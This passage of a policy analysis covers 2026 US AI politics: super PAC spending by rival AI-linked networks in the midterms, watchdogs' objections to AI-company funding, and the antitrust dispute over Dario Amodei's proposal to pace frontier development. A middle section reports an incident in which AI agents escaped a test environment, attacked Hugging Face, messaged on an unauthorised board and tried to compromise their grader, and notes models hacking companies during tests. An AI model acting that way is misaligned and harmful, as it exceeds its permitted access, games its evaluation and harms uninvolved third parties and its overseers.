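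The Leading the Future network claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). White's tracker shows only $80.8 million in contributions to the network's super PACs by late November. Some of the difference is probably money that donors promised and never paid, or gave to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept reported that the network had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which one watchdog says broke the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

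Voters would not necessarily learn from the advertisements that backers of AI companies had paid for them. In one Texas advertisement, American Mission promoted the Republican candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

Public First, the network closest to AI safety advocates, started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Its founders are former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February (Anthropic, 2026) and announced another $20 million in July.

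Some early coverage, including Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described the first gift as money for candidates. Anthropic says both gifts are only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million in May to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections. Despite the restriction, the company's gifts can still indirectly support election spending, because a nonprofit with $40 million for education can keep more of its other money for elections.

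Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, of which $20 million came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Including its July gift, Anthropic had supplied at most about two-fifths of the total. The nonprofit does not publish its donors, but Carson has said they include employees of OpenAI, Google and X, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

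Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two progressive organisers, launched the Guardrails Alliance on 18 June 2026. It had about $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, and it hoped to raise $15 million for the elections, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). According to Blavity, Thomas said people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. This language would be much more familiar to a watchdog than Public First's talk of transparency and export controls.

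| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic (for policy work), Amodei, many undisclosed donors | Tech workers, unions, parents |
| Money raised | Over $140 million claimed; $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings | Over $80 million claimed by June, then $20 million from Anthropic | About $5 million at its launch |
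| Main message | One light national rulebook will help America innovate | AI needs safeguards, and states should keep their laws unless Congress passes stronger ones | The tech industry has too much power |
| Candidates | Both parties, mostly in safe seats | Both parties, including authors of state AI laws | For Bores; against candidates backed by Leading the Future |

### The Bores primary

All three networks spent money on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with Andrew Gounardes, was running against several other candidates, including fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher. By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*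 (2026).

By the vote on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. The Guardrails Alliance, less than a week old, added $250,000. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the total from all super PACs backing Bores at $19 million. Lasher won by 39.1% to 35.0%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

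Bores's supporters therefore outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and he still lost. But a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million promoting Lasher, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported, so outside spending on the two sides was nearly equal. Lasher was also the favourite, and most of the local Democratic establishment backed him. Leading the Future's advertisements may have made a difference in a race this close, but the result is not good evidence that they did.

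If the industry aimed to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress, it failed. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment. He was in effect dismissing both Anthropic's help and OpenAI's hostility, although neither company had officially paid for an advertisement in the race.

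White had suggested before the vote that such spending was aimed at other politicians. She said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one new member of Congress would have little influence on AI regulation, but the winning side could use the victory as a warning. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project similarly said that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety and tech regulation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

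The warning seems to have backfired. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending. After heavy pressure from OpenAI employees, Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation he had planned to make to Leading the Future. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, credits the Guardrails Alliance with helping to rally tech workers. The cancelled donation may be the small group's most valuable result, since it cost Leading the Future five times what the Guardrails Alliance had in the bank at its launch, although the employees also had their own reasons to object.

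Safety donors, tech workers and unions supported Bores in parallel. There is no public evidence that Public First and the Guardrails Alliance shared a budget or agreed on a message.

### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million over the election cycle and Public First more than $63 million by its own count. Together, these sums exceed Stan's $79 million, which covers only congressional seats. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

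Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects the races it chose. It put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would almost certainly have won anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Backing a certain winner may get a group a friendlier hearing later, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

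When the industry did take a risk, it usually lost. Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million trying to keep Darline Graham, a Republican, in her Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Two other Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost, despite more than $500,000 each in support from American Mission.

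These defeats are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Republicans were losing all over the country, including several whom Public First supported. The Guardrails Alliance had announced $1.2 million in advertisements against Flint and two other candidates whom Leading the Future supported, but the national swing alone could explain Flint's defeat.

Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, lost to the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres, so the swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat. The Guardrails Alliance advertised against him and spent $300,000 supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Its money may have helped, but one race with a strong left-wing challenger is not enough to show that it was decisive.

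Most of voters' hostility to AI did not come from the super PACs. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked people to rate 39 issues in the first half of the year, AI ranked 29th in importance. Concern had been rising quickly and probably rose further by November, but people also tend to rate an issue as more important when a pollster asks about it directly.

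Campaigners drew bolder conclusions. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reported that Thomas said the story of the data-centre revolt "could not be clearer" and that Carson saw a litmus test for 2028. Many Democrats who attacked the technology industry won, but so did most Democrats in close races that night, and it is hard to know how many would have lost if they had talked only about prices.

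Public First can more safely claim to have helped some legislators who know AI policy. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with its support. It gave $3 million to a committee backing Wiener, though he was already a prominent state senator and might well have won without the money.

The candidates Leading the Future supported did not always agree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". But the industry can block a law in the Senate without a majority, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, implied when he pointed to the chamber's 60-vote threshold.

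### The objection to AI company money

A watchdog that believes nobody should trust AI executives, as Accountable Tech and its partners argued in 2023, has good reason to be wary of an ally that one of those executives funds. The ally might soften its demands to keep the next gift, or never ask for anything that would threaten the donor's business. The donor does not have to give instructions for this to happen, only choose a group that already agrees with it.

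Anthropic answered this objection when it announced the first donation. It said the policies were not for its own benefit, because effective AI governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". By July it had gone further, asking for independent evaluation of powerful models, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block a dangerous release. These rules would apply to Anthropic as much as to its competitors. Supporters of Public First can add that Leading the Future had tens of millions of dollars and that nobody else was offering to match it, which the Guardrails Alliance could not have done.

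This is a good reply to the charge that the money buys weak safety rules, but it is less convincing on market power. The priorities Anthropic listed for Public First Action in February included transparency, limits on preemption, action against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and tighter export controls on chips. They did not include breaking up companies or separating cloud providers from AI developers, which could hurt Anthropic because it depends on Amazon and Google. Export controls would mainly burden its Chinese competitors. A transparency law also costs less for a company that already publishes most of what the law requires, as Anthropic said it did when it supported SB 53.

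The reply may satisfy watchdogs who worry about incentives, since they can accept a rule that binds every company, whoever paid for the campaign. Those who think private companies have no right to this much influence will object to the $40 million itself, even if the rule is good.

Public First's choice of candidates could also cause trouble with watchdogs. In March it spent more than $1.6 million defending Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, against Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. Foushee won narrowly. Public First had an obvious reason to protect a legislator who works on AI, but some watchdogs share donors, friends and politics with candidates like Allam. They might reasonably see this as a network linked to an AI company helping an incumbent beat the left.

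The watchdogs' public statements suggest that they are suspicious of the whole industry rather than following a settled rule about funding. In 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for public money to defend against AI cyberattacks. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen replied that "Silicon Valley is the problem threatening our ways of life", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. His colleague Rick Claypool did not distinguish between the rival networks when he told Sledge that "these companies underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Haworth, by contrast, criticized Leading the Future specifically.

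Neither Public Citizen nor the Tech Oversight Project appears to have said publicly whether it would refuse to work with a group that takes Anthropic's money. OpenAI has tried to discredit its critics by linking them to Elon Musk, so watchdogs know that opponents can use an ally's donors against them.

### Foundations on both sides

Most advocacy groups depend on grants, which also come from different sources. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which has funded the Center for AI Safety among other groups. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the company's first large funding round in 2021.

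Watchdogs rely more on long-established foundations. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, for example, helped fund the launch of the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021. In October 2025 both joined Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that promised $500 million over five years to give the public more influence over AI. MacArthur leads it with Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam.

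A donor who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest even if all the profits go to charity, because the charity will have more to give away if the company grows. Watchdogs can fairly ask safety groups to disclose such links. One founder of the Future of Life Institute had invested in Anthropic, but this has not kept the institute from campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would restrict Anthropic's most ambitious work and could reduce the investment's value.

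A watchdog that refused all money from technology fortunes would have to give up Omidyar's as well, though the conflict there is less direct because eBay does not train frontier models. A more practical rule would be to refuse money from the companies a group wants to regulate, disclose donors who own shares in them, and check whether the group still criticises those companies by name.

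## The dispute over an antitrust waiver for slowing AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss safety and the pace at which they improve their models. A waiver would permit agreements between competitors that competition law might otherwise forbid. Many safety advocates had wanted a slowdown since 2023, but anti-monopoly groups exist largely to stop dominant companies from making such agreements.

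### The Hugging Face incident and the calls to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped the isolated test environment, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI research model. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the program grading them.

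Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. Safety advocates could point to agents attacking targets nobody had given them, and watchdogs could point to a company that left safeguards off while others bore the consequences.

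The same month, senior employees of several leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Encode co-organised. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing, frontier AI development, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The employees signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies.

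Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which might improve faster than people could learn to control it. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. His plan had three parts:

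- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted the waiver for the agreement among developers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes him as writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Holland & Knight's summary of his essay includes possible limits on the computation used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver for such limits would be much broader than one for conversations, and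 people arguing about the proposal often seemed to have different versions in mind.

Amodei called regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective method, better than private agreement, because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. The American Conservative quotes the passage in a hostile article, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break this law, even if it hopes others will follow.

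Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any excuse. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or restrict output, which nearly always harm customers. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight, the choice of test decides the outcome for an agreement to slow AI, because a safety argument is unlikely to save one that a court considers a naked restriction on output.

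Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason, mainly because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics rules stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies can still argue that an agreement produces better products or makes a market work better, but not that competition itself is bad for the public, because Congress has already decided otherwise.

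Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts are unlikely to accept that AI is too dangerous for competition. He is a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk and wants developers to have more freedom to cooperate on safety. He concedes that a court might treat AI more generously than engineering, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and might have to pay three times the damages if it lost.

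The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research ventures from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and the act can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act excludes agreements that restrict output.

Companies can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter does not make the agreement legal, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue, although a judge may take the department's opinion into account.

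### Two invented agreements

Suppose three frontier developers are considering two agreements. In one, they would share technical data on attacks, such as the methods hackers use against their models, the ways their own agents have escaped from tests, and the defences that worked. In the other, they would each agree not to train any model using more than a set amount of computation for six months.

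| Question | Sharing data on attacks | Capping training for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Would a court condemn it per se? | Unlikely: each company still decides what to build and sell | Quite possibly: rivals would be restricting what they develop |
| What is the best defence under the rule of reason? | The companies' products become more secure | Joint safety research needs the cap; danger alone is the argument that failed in 1978 |
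| Does the research act help? | Probably, if the companies set up a qualifying research venture | No, if the cap restricts output |
| Would a business review letter help? | Yes, and the department has reason to give one | Less: the department might refuse, and others could sue anyway |

The companies could probably share the data without a waiver. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical data on cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law in 2015 when companies make them for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers relevant AI research, but would like Congress to say so explicitly.

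The companies would still have to be careful about what else they disclosed. In an analysis on Mondaq, a law firm distinguishes threat data from information about prices, customers and strategic plans. An engineer explaining how an agent escaped might also reveal when the company plans to release the agent.

The cap is much riskier. The companies could argue that they would still sell their existing models and were limiting only an input to future ones. They could also make the cap part of a joint research project, since courts are more willing to apply the rule of reason to a restriction that supports a legitimate collaboration. But a judge would probably ask why three companies had to stop training larger models to do research together.

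Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would give a cap a more specific trigger. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but a company has little assurance that its rivals will stop too. A formal agreement provides more assurance but creates more legal risk. An intermediate version, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement.

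### Who wanted a waiver

The companies disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust waiver. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no waiver for that. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that they were discussing cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down. Lehane was probably right that such talks required no waiver, but that did not settle whether the companies could lawfully agree to cap training.

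Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* says the companies were also working on an industry standards body. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the company could not rely on the US government to lead the effort. A standards body would give companies a forum for setting their own rules, which watchdogs had feared. By October, some in the industry wanted more than a waiver for conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

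Andrew Ferguson, the Trump administration's FTC chair, was sceptical. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", he said in Washington. Speaking for himself, he said that regulation would protect established companies from new challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if those companies also wanted an exemption, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He did not oppose all cooperation between competitors, and as a commissioner in December 2024 he had voted against withdrawing the government's guidelines on it.

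Two of President Biden's leading antitrust officials reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. Lina Khan said that existing laws already dealt with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contained no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate joint security work. Their position is strong on sharing data, but it offers little to someone who thinks that every developer has to slow down at the same time.

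Anti-monopoly writers objected to the waiver more than to the talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership. Hanley has worked as a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute. The article suggests that an anti-monopoly lawyer can accept some safety cooperation, as long as the companies do not design it alone.

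Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He called a few unrestrained companies competing for market share and investment "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he did not want the industry to police itself, especially under the leadership of Amodei, whose company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. His objection was about who had legitimate authority to set the pace, and it did not depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity.

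Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules, and said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write them behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere would benefit if its larger rivals failed to get special treatment, but his objection could still be valid, because companies outside the agreement would have to live with any standard that the largest developers adopted.

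Amodei had already answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, when he said that Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as Fortune (2026) reported. He thought it too simple to say that regulation always protects incumbents or always restrains corporate power, because the effect depends on the rule. This answer is reasonable for compulsory testing that applies to Anthropic, but it works less well for an agreement among the leading companies to slow down, since they would all keep their lead over smaller firms if those firms had to slow down too.

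Independent safety advocates have a different stake from the companies. They wanted a slowdown long before Amodei did, and they would not gain market share from one. The safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports a waiver as an easy first step. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he says the laboratories should be able to talk, test each other's models and make safety agreements without their lawyers vetoing it. But he would rather rely on liability, holding a developer strictly and perhaps criminally responsible if its AI did something that would be a crime for a person.

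Felstead wanted a narrow mechanism for safety and explicitly rejected a general exemption for AI companies. Encode's letter asked for government support for pacing tools rather than a private agreement. Treating all these people as supporters of Amodei's waiver would repeat a mistake critics made in 2023.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

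According to the plaintiffs, Amodei proposed the deal on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly accepted it the same day. They traced the coordination to July, when employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They objected that the companies had taken a "shortcut", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them, replacing each company's accountability with collective restraint. They did not object to a company slowing down alone or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

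The plaintiffs' argument closely resembles the reasoning in the engineers' case. They argued that the antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too ...". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. His warning combined the safety advocates' fear of AI with the watchdogs' distrust of the companies, although neither group had brought the case.

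The plaintiffs may struggle to prove there was an agreement. Executives who praise a colleague's essay have not necessarily promised one another anything, and the employees in July had signed a request to the government. Lehane's remark about weeks of private talks helps the plaintiffs more because it gives their lawyers something to investigate. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement caused subscribers' losses. OpenAI had its own reasons to be cautious and had paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, before Amodei published his essay.

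But even a weak lawsuit can deter companies. Felstead had warned in June that a coordinated pause could lead to class actions, and this one came six days after a proposal for talks.

### Does competition make AI companies careful or careless?

The argument over the waiver depends partly on how competition affects safety. Safety advocates often describe AI development as a collective action problem. Each developer might prefer that all developers be careful, but none wants to be the only careful one. Each may also believe that it is more careful than its competitors and that the world is therefore safer if it stays ahead.

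Researchers from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled such a race, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes. Their model has two competitors. It takes account of the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Depending on these values, there are four possible situations:

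- Both competitors pause.
- Both race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will keep going.
- The leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up.

A waiver would help most when both companies want to pause but do not trust each other, because they could then agree on ways to check that the other had paused. If each company gains by racing whatever the other does, they are likely to break a voluntary agreement. If both would pause anyway, they hardly need an agreement. The New Indian Express applied the model to the United States and China. Nobody knows which of the four situations best describes OpenAI and Anthropic, and removing a legal obstacle would not be enough in some of them.

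Many watchdogs think competition disciplines companies, because customers and employees can leave a careless one. Amodei (2026) partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is modest evidence, since he is describing his own company's success. A better example may be Altman's promise, made without needing a joint agreement, that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators.

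Competition works best against harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. A business that finds its AI assistant leaking confidential files can switch suppliers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running an unreleased model, so OpenAI's customers could not have avoided that model by switching, and most of them lost nothing when it attacked another company. Liability can make a developer pay for that kind of harm, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Safety advocates have a strong argument that competition cannot be the main protection against loss of control during training.

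Competitors should not necessarily be in charge of solving a problem just because competition causes it. Companies that meet to discuss how fast to develop AI could use the same meetings to discuss prices or exclude a rival. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

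### Would break-ups worsen the race?

Anti-monopoly thinking about AI extends beyond breaking up companies. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that an oligopoly controls the technologies that a booming market for AI applications depends on. They think rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust cases brought after harm occurs. That preference leaves room for cooperation with safety advocates, who also want rules in place before a dangerous model exists.

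The effect of a break-up would depend on what the government separated. Splitting a frontier developer into two competing laboratories could add another company that would have to agree to a slowdown. It would also shrink the leader's advantage, giving each company more reason to hurry. But each new laboratory would start with only part of the original's staff and computing power, so progress might slow for a while.

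Separating cloud companies from AI developers, as the Zero Trust groups proposed, could reduce the pressure on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to promote their own AI, and could make it harder for developers to get enormous sums from them. Separation would not create a new frontier laboratory in the same way, but an independent cloud company would want to rent its computers to as many developers as possible, and some of them might join the AI race. A newly independent laboratory might also release products faster to replace money its parent had supplied.

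Nobody has tried either kind of break-up on frontier AI, so these predictions are based on incentives. Splitting a leading laboratory would probably make the race worse if nothing limited how fast the two halves could move. The effect of separating the cloud business is harder to judge. Safety advocates who share Forethought's worry about coups also have a reason not to want one dominant developer. If every developer faced the same public limits, the number of competitors would matter less for safety, and the two groups would have less to disagree about.

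### Limits imposed by government

If a law required developers to stop training when a model crossed a defined danger threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear. As Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding legal duty are not conspiring with each other. The same reasoning should apply to a court-ordered halt, which some campaigners sought.

Amodei turned to legislation on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes his proposals in more detail:

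- Developers would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to employees'.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The law would make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

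He also wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Both points address objections watchdogs had raised to the preemption bills and to the first version of California's SB 813.

Anthropic took some steps alone, which antitrust law allows. It planned to try a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one Amodei wanted the law to require. It also postponed the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A delay of at least six weeks is a significant setback for a company competing with other developers, but Anthropic chose the length and could change its mind.

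Government limits would probably satisfy more people in both groups than a private agreement. A public body would set the pace, which answers Karpf's main objection, and safety advocates would get rules that bind even unwilling companies. Ferguson would have less reason for suspicion, because the companies would be asking for regulation without an antitrust exemption, but he would still have reason to check whether the rules kept new competitors out. Legislators could reduce that risk by applying the strictest duties only to frontier models.

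The choice of evaluators could still divide the groups. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and would pay it $1 billion over five years. In *Pick Your Poison*, the podcast's host says auditors have told him for years that their top priority must be getting invited back. In 2023, watchdogs made the same complaint about company-paid audits. Inspectors appointed and paid by the government would be better, although they would need to understand what they were inspecting.

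Limits on self-improvement would also be hard to enforce from a distance. The New Indian Express compares them with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which allowed underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. American inspectors could enter an American data centre, so a domestic law should be easier to enforce than a treaty with China. The inspectors would still need access to records showing which model the company was using and for what.

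Some campaigners would remain dissatisfied. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute want much stronger restrictions. Anti-monopoly groups could accept his speed limits and still object that the same companies would control the market when the limits ended. Both groups also have to consider who would enforce the limits. Lau and colleagues report that in July the Trump administration was considering a new body to vet models "with industry input". A watchdog might see little improvement in replacing an agreement among companies with a regulator those companies helped run.

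### The position at the end of 2026

By the end of November, the companies still had no general permission to coordinate a slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies resisted Amodei's proposal.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower antitrust exemption that had better prospects. It would cover sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This would allow an agreement like the hypothetical one on attacks, but not a cap on training. In September, Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed source, that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Congress still hoped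 to pass the bill by the end of the year.

The Justice Department was considering new guidance, and Stanley Woodward, who headed its antitrust work, invited any frontier developer with a specific concern to ask for a meeting. Most of the experts whose answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published on 17 November also preferred this route. They generally opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance or a prompt business review letter could help. The Chamber did not print a count of the answers, but its experts' reluctance is notable because a business lobby might have been expected to find more support for the companies' request.

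Several members of Congress were working on rules that would not depend on an agreement among rival companies. After the Hugging Face incident, Senator Mark Warner proposed testing frontier models before release, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a way to shut down the most powerful systems. Senate Republican leader John Thune was negotiating another bill on safeguards and federal testing with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Lehane said OpenAI was open to that bill and supported the framework by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

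Democrats would control both houses from January but had not decided who should write their AI legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, while Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both houses. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a separate AI panel because they wanted to protect their own authority.

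## The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development

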